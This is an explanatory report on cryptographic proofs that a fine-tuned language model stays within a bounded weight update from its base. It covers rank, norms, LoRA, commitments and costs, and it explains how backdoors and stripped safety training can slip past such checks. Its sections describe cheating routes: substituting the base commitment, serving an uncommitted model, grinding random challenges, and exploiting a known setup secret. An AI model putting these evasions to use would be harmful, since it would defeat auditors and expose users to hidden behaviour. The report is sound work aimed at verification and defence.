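# Proofs that a fine-tuned model stays close to its base, and what they mean for safety

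## Background: weight updates, adapters and zero-knowledge proofs

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It is the standard way to adapt a large language model to a new task, because the expensive part, training the base model, is already done. Whoever does the fine-tuning can also strip out safety training or plant hidden behaviour. An outsider with both sets of weights could check how far the model has moved from its base by subtracting one set from the other. But developers often keep their weights secret, and then the outsider has to rely on the developer's claims.

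Cryptography lets a developer prove that a fine-tuned model equals a publicly fixed base model plus a change of limited size or complexity, without revealing the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) sets up the problem with three parties: a trusted provider who releases the base model, an untrusted fine-tuner who alters it, and a verifier, such as a regulator or auditor, who chooses the limit and decides whether to accept the result. A hostile fine-tuner may poison the training data or edit the weights by hand.

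Such a proof checks only the form of the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights, so it takes far less computation than a training proof, which shows that given weights came out of a stated training procedure. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training proof that covers every forward pass, gradient and parameter update of a fine-tuning run.

### Weights and updates

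A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers called weights. Text enters as lists of numbers (vectors), and each layer multiplies those vectors by its matrices, with some simpler operations in between. Shang and colleagues tested their proofs on OpenAI's GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Each of its twelve layers has four attention matrices of 768 by 768 and two larger feedforward matrices, one 768 by 3072 and the other 3072 by 768. Those 72 matrices hold about 85 million of the weights. Most of the rest are in a table that converts words and word fragments into vectors.

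Fine-tuning changes the numbers and leaves the layout alone. Write W0 for the base model's weights and W* for the fine-tuned ones. The update is Δ = W* − W0, subtracted entry by entry, one matrix at a time. A structural bound is a limit on some measure of Δ, and four measures matter. Take this small update as an example:

```
3  0  0
0  4  0
0  0  0
```

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that sum to it. Each product is a whole matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The example needs two such products, one for the 3 and one for the 4, so its rank is 2. A 3 by 3 matrix has rank at most 3.

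The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 16) = 5. The spectral norm is the most the matrix can stretch a vector of length one. Multiplying the example by the vector (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 4, 0), and no vector of length one gives a longer result, so the spectral norm is 4. Sparsity is the number of changed entries, here two out of nine.

It is tempting to treat all of these as versions of one idea, "a small change". They come apart very easily.

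| Update to a 3 by 3 matrix | Rank | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 on the diagonal (the example) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 in every entry | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9 |
| 0.001 along the whole diagonal | 3 | about 0.0017 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 in one corner | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The update with 1,000 in every entry has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero update, but it would wreck any model. The update with 0.001 along the diagonal has full rank but would probably go unnoticed. The update in the last row is as sparse as possible because it changes only one entry, but that change is enormous.

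A few inequalities relate these measures. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the Frobenius norm never exceeds the spectral norm times the square root of the rank. For a full-rank 4096 by 4096 matrix, the Frobenius norm can therefore be up to 64 times the spectral norm. An update with k changed entries also has rank at most k. But limiting rank or sparsity doesn't limit either norm, so a verifier who knows only that an update has rank 8 doesn't know how large it is. A norm limit above zero also leaves the rank unrestricted.

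### LoRA adapters and merging

Low-rank updates get so much attention because a very popular training method produces them automatically. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new version of a model is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W0 and training only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, Δ = BA. If W0 has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, for some small r. The product has the same dimensions as W0, but its rank cannot exceed r. B starts as all zeros, so training begins at the base model.

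A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, but a rank-8 update to it needs only 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. These are ordinary settings. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4096 as its example of a matrix dimension. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred fine-tuned versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

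Hu and colleagues conjectured that low-rank updates are enough because the change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank". They found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288. A low-rank change can still be large, because the method doesn't limit the entries of B and A, and it multiplies their product by an adjustable constant. Scaling an adapter up a thousandfold leaves its rank unchanged. Hu and colleagues also note that raising r to the full rank of the matrix roughly recovers ordinary fine-tuning, so a rank bound of 4096 on a 4096 by 4096 matrix doesn't restrict the update.

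A LoRA adapter can run alongside the frozen weights, with the computer calculating W0x and BAx separately for each input x and adding the results. Merging the adapter means computing W0 + BA once, saving the sum as a single matrix and using it to run the model. The merged model is as fast as a fully fine-tuned one, and anyone who still has B and A can undo the merge by subtracting their product. Someone who has only the merged file sees 16.8 million numbers and can't tell the rank of the change from them. Rounding in the stored sum can also change the exact rank, which complicates the proofs.

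### Commitments

Before proving anything about two models, a developer commits to their weights, so that it cannot pick convenient ones after learning the verifier's question. A commitment is a short string that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. The developer can later open it by revealing the weights. The textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives two properties that a commitment needs. It is binding if the committer cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding if the string reveals nothing about the value inside.

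The Pedersen commitment, one of Thaler's main examples, both hides a number and binds the developer to it. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random number z and publishes g^m · h^z, where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. The random factor h^z masks m completely. The commitment is binding because recovering an exponent in this group is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could recover it, which would break the binding property.

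Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, and dividing one by the other gives a commitment to their difference. A verifier who holds commitments to an old weight and a new weight can therefore compute a commitment to the change between them without help and without knowing either weight.

Shang and colleagues point out that a commitment such as a 32-byte hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights is enough for an integrity check, but it can't be used to tell a rank-8 update from an arbitrary rewrite of the model. To show which of these was made, the developer needs a proof.

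### Soundness and zero knowledge

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover who knows something tries to convince a verifier of a statement about it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes such proofs in terms of a statement, a public instance and a secret witness. For fine-tuning, the statement might be "these two models differ by an update of rank at most 8 in every matrix". The instance is the commitments to the two models and the number 8. The witness is the models' weights and the random numbers used to open the commitments.

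A proof system should be complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds, and sound, meaning that a false statement gets past the verifier only with a stated small probability. That probability comes from random spot checks, which can be very effective, as an example adapted from Thaler shows. Suppose two people hold the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) and want to check whether the lists match without sending them in full. They treat the lists as the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x. One person picks a random whole number x from 0 to 10, computes the remainder when their polynomial's value is divided by 11, and sends x and the remainder to the other, who does the same calculation and compares. The polynomials differ by x², which leaves remainder zero only when x = 0, so ten of the eleven choices of x expose the mismatch.

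Using a prime larger than 11 makes a missed difference much less likely. For lists of n entries and a prime p, the chance of missing a difference is at most (n − 1)/p. This bound is about one in 2^232 for the 16.8 million entries of a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a prime near 2^256. Proof systems can use this check against a cheating prover because they make the prover commit to its entries before it learns the random point.

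Many practical systems are sound only against a prover who cannot break the underlying cryptography. Thaler reserves the word "argument" for these systems, though cryptographers often call them "proofs" too.

Zero knowledge protects the prover by ensuring that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. For example, suppose someone draws a card from a full deck, keeps it face down, and shows all 26 black cards from the remainder. This proves that the hidden card is red without revealing which red card it is. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if there is a simulator, an efficient procedure that receives only the statement and produces transcripts that nobody can feasibly tell apart from real exchanges between prover and verifier. Because the verifier could produce such a transcript without the prover, the real exchange leaks nothing more than the statement's truth.

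### Why the weights become integers

These proofs rely on exact arithmetic, but neural networks have fractional weights such as 0.0123, which computers store to limited precision and round after nearly every operation. This rounding would make a check that two quantities are equal fail even for honest provers. The proofs therefore work in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual rules. When p is prime, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a field if each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Division then also gives whole numbers. With p = 5, for example, 3 × 2 = 6, which has remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 2, and 4/3 becomes 4 × 2 = 8, which has remainder 3. Taking remainders also stops the numbers from growing without limit during a long calculation.

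To represent weights in a field, the developer multiplies them by a fixed factor and rounds to the nearest integer. With a factor of 10,000, 0.0123 becomes 123 and −0.0123 becomes p − 123. Shang and colleagues use a fixed-point encoding of this kind. Liao and colleagues also scale and round values in their training proof, and they add a check that each rounding remainder stays within its permitted range.

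The proof covers only the rounded integers, so it applies to a deployed model only if that model runs on the same numbers. A field also has no natural notion of "small", since −1 becomes p − 1, the largest element, so inequalities such as a limit on a norm need extra techniques, while equations carry over easily.

### Refusals, backdoors and the question of safety

This report uses two kinds of behaviour as the main tests of how useful a structural bound is. The first is refusal, a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. Developers usually train models to refuse by fine-tuning them, so the habit results from a weight update, and a later update can remove it.

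A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase, is in the input. The model can behave normally on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

Shang and colleagues name backdoors and the removal of safety training among the attacks that motivate their work. They acknowledge that their proofs enforce the declared structure of an update but do not guarantee benign behaviour. Zero knowledge makes it harder to infer behaviour from structure, because by design the verifier learns only the bound on Δ, not what data the developer used or which behaviours changed. This leaves open what a verifier learns about safety from a proof that a hidden update is small or simple.

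## Proving where the weights ended up or how they got there

A developer who keeps a fine-tuned model secret can offer an outsider two kinds of proof. A training proof shows that the weights came from running a stated procedure on stated data. An endpoint proof shows that the weights differ from the base by an update in a permitted class, such as updates of rank at most 8 in every matrix.

A proof of how the weights were produced can also establish a fact about where they ended up. For example, a proof of a rank-8 LoRA run establishes that the update has rank at most 8. But a proof that the update has rank at most 8 doesn't establish that a LoRA run produced it, since someone could have chosen the entries of B and A by hand, without any training.

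### Fine-tuning integrity

Shang, Yu and Chen use the name fine-tuning integrity for the property that an endpoint proof establishes. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, a revised version of that paper, define it through a relation on two commitments. Call the commitments C0 and C*, and call the class of permitted updates F. The relation holds when:

- C0 opens to some weights W0
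- C* opens to some weights W*
- W* − W0 belongs to F

F can impose a different limit on each matrix, so a policy can freeze some layers and allow changes in others. For GPT-2, Shang and Chen allowed updates of rank up to 8 in the 48 attention matrices, updates of norm up to 3.0 in the 24 feedforward matrices, and 200 changed entries in the table of word vectors.

The provider publishes C0, the fine-tuner publishes C* and the proof, and the verifier checks the proof against the policy. The verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, has to set the policy, because a fine-tuner who could choose F would make it loose enough to permit any update.

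The adversary in this definition is a fine-tuner who controls the whole pipeline and can use any data and any feasible method to build its proof. It wins only if the verifier accepts an update outside F, so a harmful update inside F doesn't count. Shang and Chen illustrate the threat with a cloud service that promises updates of rank at most 4 and then plants a backdoor that needs rank 20. A sound proof system would reject that backdoor because its rank is too high, but would accept one that needed only rank 4. Much of the safety case for endpoint proofs therefore depends on Shang and Chen's empirical claim that backdoors and the removal of safety training typically require larger, denser or higher-rank updates than ordinary fine-tuning does.

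The formal definition also has a gap. Under it, a proof system is sound if the verifier almost never accepts when no suitable W0 and W* exist. But a perfectly hiding commitment, such as Pedersen's, is consistent with every possible value. Suitable weights therefore always exist, even if the prover doesn't know them, and a verifier who accepted everything would satisfy the definition. The standard fix is to require that the prover *knows* suitable weights, meaning that an efficient procedure could extract them from any prover who succeeds. The binding property then stops the prover from switching to other weights later. Work that builds on this definition should use the stronger requirement.

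### One update, two histories

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model. Ana trains on ordinary customer-service conversations. Ben mixes in poisoned examples, hoping to plant a backdoor. By coincidence or design, both end up with exactly the same weight update Δ.

Ana's and Ben's endpoint proofs establish the same fact. Better cryptography would not help a verifier tell them apart, because the relation being proved does not include the training data. A training proof could distinguish them, provided that each developer had to commit to a dataset first.

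A coincidence like this is easy to construct in a small model. Suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts y as wx, and trains for one step on the squared error ½(wx − y)². If it starts at w = 0, the gradient is −xy. Ana's example is x = 1, y = 2 and Ben's is x = 2, y = 1, so both get a gradient of −2. With a learning rate of 0.5, both move to w = 1. In a large model, any two batches with the same average gradient also produce the same step.

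If the updates are identical, so are the models, and either both contain the backdoor or neither does. A verifier who cares only about behaviour therefore has no reason to prefer Ana's model. The training history still matters to a verifier who wants to know whether the developer used private records or unlicensed text.

The harder case for safety is when Ana and Ben end up with different updates that both belong to F. Their models can then behave differently, but zero knowledge hides which member of F a developer holds, so the proof still doesn't let the verifier tell them apart. F is also usually huge. Even a rank-8 limit lets the fine-tuner choose any numbers for B and A.

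### A faithful run on harmful data

A training proof has the opposite weakness. Suppose Ben commits to a dataset of dangerous requests paired with helpful answers, declares an ordinary LoRA procedure and follows it exactly. His training proof is valid, but his model may have stopped refusing dangerous requests.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system in which an auditor reruns randomly chosen steps of a fine-tuning job. The system is meant to address seven families of cheating, including skipped steps and altered learning rates. The paper puts harmful data that the trainer has openly committed to out of scope.

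One response is to put conditions on the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) has the trainer commit to the whole dataset before training begins. Each example is tagged with its source, licence and policy category, and the proof enforces a quota for each category, such as 600 medical examples per pass through the data. This is useful for licensing and for sensitive records. Its value for safety depends on the tags being accurate, because the proof counts tags without checking content, so a dataset can meet every quota even if someone has tagged a poisoned example "general".

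A training proof can still help an auditor who is allowed to read the committed dataset, because it shows that these are the examples the developer used. The auditor still has to judge whether they are harmless.

### What the proofs cost

The table sets two training proofs beside an endpoint proof.

| System | What the prover's time covers | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
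| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | Six models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step, default batch of 64 examples | Not stated | 16.8 seconds (rank 8) or 31.2 seconds (rank 16) | Under 0.2 seconds for a whole run |
| Fine-tuning integrity | The complete update | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 6.2 minutes | About 0.01 seconds |

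Liao and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Creating the commitments took between 156 and 554 seconds, on top of the proving time in the table. Much of that work should be needed only once, since LoRA leaves the base weights frozen. An ordinary training step on the 3-billion-weight model took 0.89 seconds, and proving it took about 137 times as long. Liao and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly three orders of magnitude, which is more than their figures support. Even at the measured speeds, a short run of 1,000 single-example steps would take between 34 and 69 hours to prove on one GPU.

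Akgül and colleagues link the training steps by including digests of the model before and after each step in that step's proof. The prover then folds the step proofs into one final proof of about 4 megabytes. This proof covers the whole path from the public starting weights to the released ones, including the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the choice of batches. Their timings work out to about a quarter of a second per example, hundreds of times faster than VeriLoRA. But the paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, so it is impossible to tell how much of the speedup comes from a better method rather than a smaller model.

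Both systems also prove training in integer arithmetic, although GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, which are rounded fractions. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accept this mismatch in proofs of a model's outputs but not in proofs of its training, which are meant to show which operations the hardware performed. They propose a system that would check the floating-point operations directly, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. For now, a developer who wants a training proof has to train in integer arithmetic. In the main tests by Akgül and colleagues, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

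An endpoint proof avoids most of this. The two sets of weights must be expressed as integers, but the training doesn't have to use integer arithmetic. The number of training steps doesn't affect the proving time. In Shang and Chen's tests, proving a rank bound on one 4096 by 4096 matrix took 28.6 seconds. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 128 attention matrices of that size, so proving the bound for all of them would take about an hour at the same speed.

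The prototype only simulates its polynomial commitments, a central piece of the cryptography, so a secure implementation could be considerably slower than these endpoint timings suggest. It would have to be much slower still before it took as long as proving thousands of training steps.

### Proving that an adapter works with a base

ZKLoRA, a protocol from 2025, sounds as if it belongs in the same table, but it proves something else. Roy, Potash and Villagra, in *ZKLoRA*, start from a user who has an open base model and wants an adapter from an outside contributor. The user wants evidence that the adapter works with this particular base. The contributor doesn't want to hand over the adapter's weights until the two sides have met certain conditions. So they run the model jointly, and the contributor proves that it applied its hidden adapter correctly. Checking takes one to two seconds per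 adapter module. (To add to the confusion, Liao and colleagues called their own system zkLoRA in a preprint before renaming it VeriLoRA.)

This proof covers only how the model is run. It doesn't establish what data the contributor trained on or limit how far the adapter moves the model. A contributor with a backdoored adapter can pass by applying that adapter honestly, and the user will see nothing odd unless a test input happens to contain the trigger.

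*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems into proofs of inference (running a model), proofs of training steps, and proofs of some property of training. ZKLoRA is a proof of inference. An endpoint proof is closest to the third group, since it certifies a property of the result without proving each training step.

Other proofs in that last group deal with behaviour more directly. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a model before the auditor picks test inputs, then proves what score the hidden model gets on them. The inputs could be requests that the model should refuse. As with an endpoint proof, the computation needed doesn't depend on the length of training, and proving the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model took 131 seconds. The result covers only the inputs that the auditor thought to try, which is a serious limit when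 checking for backdoors. An endpoint proof covers all the weights but doesn't show what the model outputs for any input.

### When no proof is needed

A verifier with both the base and fine-tuned weights can measure the update directly and needs no proof. Anyone can do this when both models are open-weight. An auditor with confidential access to both sets of weights can do it too, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor.

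A proof of rank is also unnecessary when the fine-tuner delivers the adapter as a separate file and the user adds it to their own copy of the base, because the dimensions of B and A already cap the rank. The user can compute the update's Frobenius norm without building the full update. The square of the norm equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of BᵀB multiplied by AAᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For rank 8, BᵀB and AAᵀ are each 8 by 8.

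For example, let B be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 4). Then BᵀB = 5 and AAᵀ = 25, and their product is 125. The full update BA has entries 3, 4, 6 and 8, whose squares also add up to 125.

An auditor can check even the training history without zero-knowledge proofs if the developer is willing to share its data and intermediate weights. Xia and colleagues tried this on a 100-step LoRA run of a 7-billion-weight model in which they had planted three violations. The trainer sealed its records before the auditor drew ten steps at random. The auditor's rerun exposed a false entry after about two and a half minutes, while the training itself took six. The record-keeping and the GPU settings that make a rerun match exactly slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 percent.

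So an endpoint proof is worth having only when the fine-tuner has merged the update into the model and won't show the merged weights to the person who needs assurance. The obvious example is a company that sells access to a fine-tuned model through an API.

### What an endpoint proof takes for granted

An endpoint proof measures distance from a base, so it doesn't rule out flaws that were already in the base. If the base contains a backdoor, a fine-tuner who changes nothing satisfies every bound, and the resulting model has the same backdoor.

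The verifier also has to be sure that C0 is a commitment to the right base. Shang and Chen assume that it is correct and publicly available, yet in their protocol for norm bounds the prover computes and publishes both commitments. If a verifier accepted C0 from the fine-tuner without comparing it with the provider's published value, the fine-tuner could doctor the base, commit to the doctored version and prove a tiny update from there. When Xia and colleagues removed safeguards from part of their own system one at a time, they also found that a trainer could swap the base model undetected if each record didn't include a fingerprint of the agreed training specification. If the provider's commitment hides its contents, the provider also has to give the fine-tuner the random number used to create it, which the fine-tuner needs to prove anything about C0.

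If a verifier lets each approved model serve as the base for the next round of fine-tuning, the updates add up. Ten rank-8 updates can combine into one of rank 80, and ten updates of norm 3 can combine into one of norm 30, even though each proof is valid. Measuring each new version against the original base avoids this.

Finally, the proof is about the model inside C*, and the relation doesn't connect C* to the model that answers users' questions. A company could commit to a harmless model and serve a different one. It could also serve the committed model with a second adapter, or with instructions that users never see.

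Proofs of inference can close part of this gap. In *NanoZK* (2026), for instance, the prover's inputs include the model's weights, the user's text and a commitment to the model, so a verifier can compare that commitment with C*. The two systems would need to use the same commitment scheme, or the company would also need to prove that both commitments contain the same weights. These proofs are also slow to produce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that zkLLM, the fastest system in their comparison, takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that newer systems prove a whole generated answer at once instead of proving each word separately. A company could also prove only a random sample of its answers, if it had to commit to all of them before learning which ones the verifier would pick.

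## Proving that an update has low rank

Low rank suits a proof well because a low-rank update is the sum of a few products, each of a column and a row, and those columns and rows are the evidence. A developer who trained a LoRA adapter already has them in B and A, and only has to show that it has them, without revealing them. Shang and Chen do this by turning matrices into polynomials, which lets a verifier compare 16.8 million entries at a single random point.

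### From matrices to polynomials

To turn a matrix into a polynomial, number its rows and columns from zero and use the entry in row i and column j as the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. Take this update:

```
1  2
2  4
```

The update's polynomial is 1 + 2X + 2Y + 4XY. The update has rank 1 because it is the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 2), and its polynomial factors the same way, into (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y). In general, a column times a row becomes a polynomial in X alone times a polynomial in Y alone. So an update has rank at most r exactly when its polynomial is a sum of r such products, f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + fᵣ(X)gᵣ(Y).

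The protocol relies on polynomial commitments. These let a prover reveal a hidden polynomial's value at one point, and prove that the value is right, without revealing the polynomial itself. For each matrix there are five steps:

1. The provider commits to the polynomial of W0, and the fine-tuner commits to the polynomial of W*.
2. The fine-tuner commits to r polynomials in X and r polynomials in Y.
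3. The verifier picks two random field elements, x and y.
4. The fine-tuner opens every commitment at that point, which gives the verifier 2r + 2 numbers.
5. The verifier subtracts the base polynomial's value from the fine-tuned one's and accepts if the result equals f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + fᵣ(x)gᵣ(y).

For example, suppose the verifier picks x = 3 and y = 5 in the field of 101 elements. The update above has the value 1 + 6 + 10 + 60 = 77. The committed factors give 7 × 11 = 77, so the verifier accepts.

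If the fine-tuner changes the 4 to a 5, the update has rank 2 and no longer factors. Suppose the fine-tuner commits to the same two factors anyway. The verifier then gets 92 on one side and 77 on the other. The two sides differ by XY, which is zero only when x or y is zero. That happens at 201 of the 10,201 possible points, or about 2%. Committing to different factors wouldn't improve the odds, because the difference would still be a nonzero polynomial of the form a + bX + cY + dXY, which is zero at 201 points at most.

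These odds hold only if the fine-tuner commits before it learns the point. If it had known the verifier would pick (3, 5), it could have committed to the constants f = 92 and g = 1, whose product matches. The same trick works for an update of any rank.

In practice, a prover usually computes the random point by hashing its own commitments, so no live verifier is needed. The fine-tuner still can't know the point before it commits, but it can keep changing its commitments and hashing again until it gets a lucky point, which would take about 50 attempts in the toy field. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured such an attack on their own proofs of model outputs, which check only a random sample of the calculation. On GPT-2, each attempt to draw a more convenient sample took 12.5 milliseconds. A rank proof can prevent this attack by using a much larger field.

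### The error for real matrices

The general rule is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. A nonzero polynomial of total degree D, evaluated at a random point in a field of q elements, equals zero with probability at most D/q. In the toy case D is 2, so the bound is 2/101, almost exactly the 2% found by counting.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the highest powers of X and Y are both 4095, so D is 8190, just under 2¹³. With a field of 2²⁵⁶ elements, the chance that a false claim passes is below 2¹³/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻²⁴³. Shang and Chen's example field is slightly smaller, with just under 2²⁵⁵ elements, which raises the bound to about 2⁻²⁴². A cheater who tried 2⁸⁰ different points would still have almost no chance. The bound is the same for an update of rank 9 as for a complete rewrite of the matrix.

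Shang and Chen also submitted rank-16 updates under a rank-8 limit, and the verifier rejected all 500. This is a reasonable check that the code works, but it can't confirm an error rate anywhere near 2⁻²⁴³, so confidence in that rate has to come from the lemma. A verifier that accepted one forgery in 500 on average would still have a better than one-in-three chance of rejecting all 500.

The proof concerns rank in the field, which can be lower than ordinary rank. In the toy field 105 equals 4, so replacing the 4 with 105 raises the ordinary rank to 2 but leaves the field rank at 1. With a rank-8 limit, changes to real weights are too small for this to happen. A matrix has rank above 8 only if some 9 by 9 selection of its rows and columns has a nonzero determinant. If the developer scales weights by 2¹⁶ and no weight changes by more than 1, every such determinant is smaller than 2¹⁵⁹, so it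 can't be a nonzero multiple of a prime near 2²⁵⁵. Strictly, the developer should also prove that the changes stay within that range.

A more serious problem is that step 4 reveals too much for a zero-knowledge proof. The commitments hide the polynomials, but the fine-tuner reveals the polynomials' values at (x, y), and each value is a fixed combination of hidden weights. Shang and Chen argue that the commitments' hiding property protects the weights, but that property does not cover the revealed values. A rival who suspects that the secret model is a copy of some leaked one can evaluate the leaked model's polynomial at the same point and compare. A developer who reused the same f and g in 4,096 proofs, each at a different point, would reveal both completely, since 4,096 values determine a polynomial with 4,096 coefficients. The standard fix is to keep the opened values inside commitments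 too and prove the final equation about them in zero knowledge. For rank 8, this requires eight small multiplication proofs per matrix, which take little compute.

### What the published costs leave out

For a rank-8 update, Shang and Chen report proofs of 4 to 10 kilobytes per matrix and a checking time of about 5 milliseconds. Neither figure depends on the size of the matrix, because the verifier handles only 18 opened values and their proofs. Both increase with the limit on rank, since each extra unit adds another pair of polynomials.

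The prover, by contrast, has to process every entry, so doubling the width and height of a matrix roughly quadruples the work. Shang and Chen report 8.2 minutes for a complete 7-billion-weight transformer, which is hard to reconcile with their 28.6 seconds for a single 4096 by 4096 matrix. At 28.6 seconds per matrix, the attention matrices alone would take about an hour. The two figures presumably come from different implementations or hardware, and the slower per-matrix figure is the safer basis for planning.

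Both may be too low, because the prototype only simulates its polynomial commitments. For the same reason, the trial with 500 forgeries tested the polynomial check but not whether a cheater could break the commitments.

The design uses KZG commitments, a common type. *ZKTorch* (2025) defines the commitment to a polynomial f as g raised to the power f(τ), where τ is a secret number chosen during setup. Anyone who learns τ can open commitments to false values. A real deployment would therefore need a setup ceremony, in which many parties generate the public parameters together and τ stays unknown as long as at least one of them is honest. Lim and Yong generated their parameters with their own software, and warn that such parameters are adequate for measuring performance but not secure against whoever made them. Other commitment schemes need no secret, but their proofs are larger and slower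 to check.

Committing to the weights would take most of the missing time. The prover has to multiply a separate point on an elliptic curve by each weight and then add up the results. *Need for zkSpeed* (2025) describes this sum as a bottleneck for provers, since adding two points typically takes tens of ordinary multiplications.

Measurements from other systems give a fair idea of how long a commitment takes. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) committed to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 in 531 seconds and the 13-billion-weight version in 986 seconds, using one A100 GPU. Its commitment scheme is different but relies on the same kind of sum. Its weights were also small integers, which can make the sum faster. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks for AI models, gives a figure for full-size 256-bit numbers. Its reference program processes 262,144 points in 59 milliseconds on an H100,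 a newer GPU. At that speed, one 4096 by 4096 matrix would take 3.8 seconds and 7 billion weights would take 26 minutes.

So a realistic estimate is 10 to 25 minutes on one data-centre GPU for a 7-billion-weight model, and perhaps 1.5 to 4.5 hours for 70 billion. The added time is significant, but it doesn't change the comparison with training proofs. It also depends heavily on the hardware. *if-ZKP* (2024) measured about 40,000 points per second on a single processor thread with an older library, and at that rate 7 billion weights would take two days.

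The provider needs to commit to the base only once, but every new fine-tuned version needs its own commitment. Committing can take longer than proving. When Liang and colleagues certified test scores for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, committing took 138 to 206 seconds and proving took 41 to 59 seconds. The fine-tuner also has to produce opening proofs, and opening one matrix polynomial requires another sum about as long as the one in the commitment. To reduce this work, the fine-tuner can combine all the matrices of the same shape, using random multipliers, and open the combination once.

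Memory becomes a problem before time does. Each weight occupies 32 bytes as a field element, so the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 fills 2.24 terabytes. Lim and Yong nevertheless computed a commitment to it by keeping the weights on disk and processing them in batches. Loading and committing used at most 387 gigabytes of memory.

All this assumes that the provider has published a polynomial commitment to the base weights. If it has published only an ordinary hash, the fine-tuner has to prove that the hash and the polynomial commitment cover the same weights. *Artemis* (2024) measured how much work such a link adds to proofs of model outputs. Recomputing a SHA-256 hash inside the proof multiplied the prover's work by 18 to 27 for two small image classifiers. Poseidon, a hash designed for use in proofs, still multiplied it by about 3 to 19. If the base is open-weight, the fine-tuner can skip this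 step, because the verifier can download the base, check the hash and compute the base polynomial's value at (x, y) itself, which takes seconds per matrix.

### Rounding after a merge

The protocol tests for exact low rank, which the update in a merged model almost never has, because the merged weights are rounded when they are stored. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, and near 0.02 it is about 0.00012. If merging an adapter changes a weight of that size by 0.00003, the result rounds back to the old value. A change of 0.00009 becomes about 0.00012.

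A small example shows what this does to rank. Measure changes in units of the gap, and let the adapter's update be the matrix on the left:

```
0.4  0.8        0  1
0.8  1.6        1  2
```

The second row on the left is twice the first, so the rank is 1. After rounding, the stored change is the matrix on the right, which has rank 2. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, rounding millions of entries separately will usually raise the rank of the stored change to the maximum or close to it.

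These losses are common. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) gives the rule that bfloat16 loses every change smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some changes up to 1/256. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that the median weight size in five open language models was between 0.010 and 0.018. At those sizes, a change has to exceed about 0.00003 to 0.00006 to be kept.

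Some weights in a stored fine-tuned model are exactly the same as in its base. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 0.6 to 18.8 percent of weights were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and 36 to 92 percent after reinforcement learning, which typically makes smaller changes. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) found that 26 to 79 percent were unchanged in models of 7 to 8 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning or on human preferences. These comparisons didn't test merged adapters, and some of the changes were lost to rounding during training, but storing a merged weight rounds it in the same way.

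So a developer who honestly trains a rank-8 adapter, merges it and commits to the stored file will fail a rank-8 check. Shang and Chen recommend a limit of twice the training rank when the verifier doesn't know the fine-tuning method, but this doesn't solve the rounding problem, because rounding can raise the rank of a rank-8 update well past 16.

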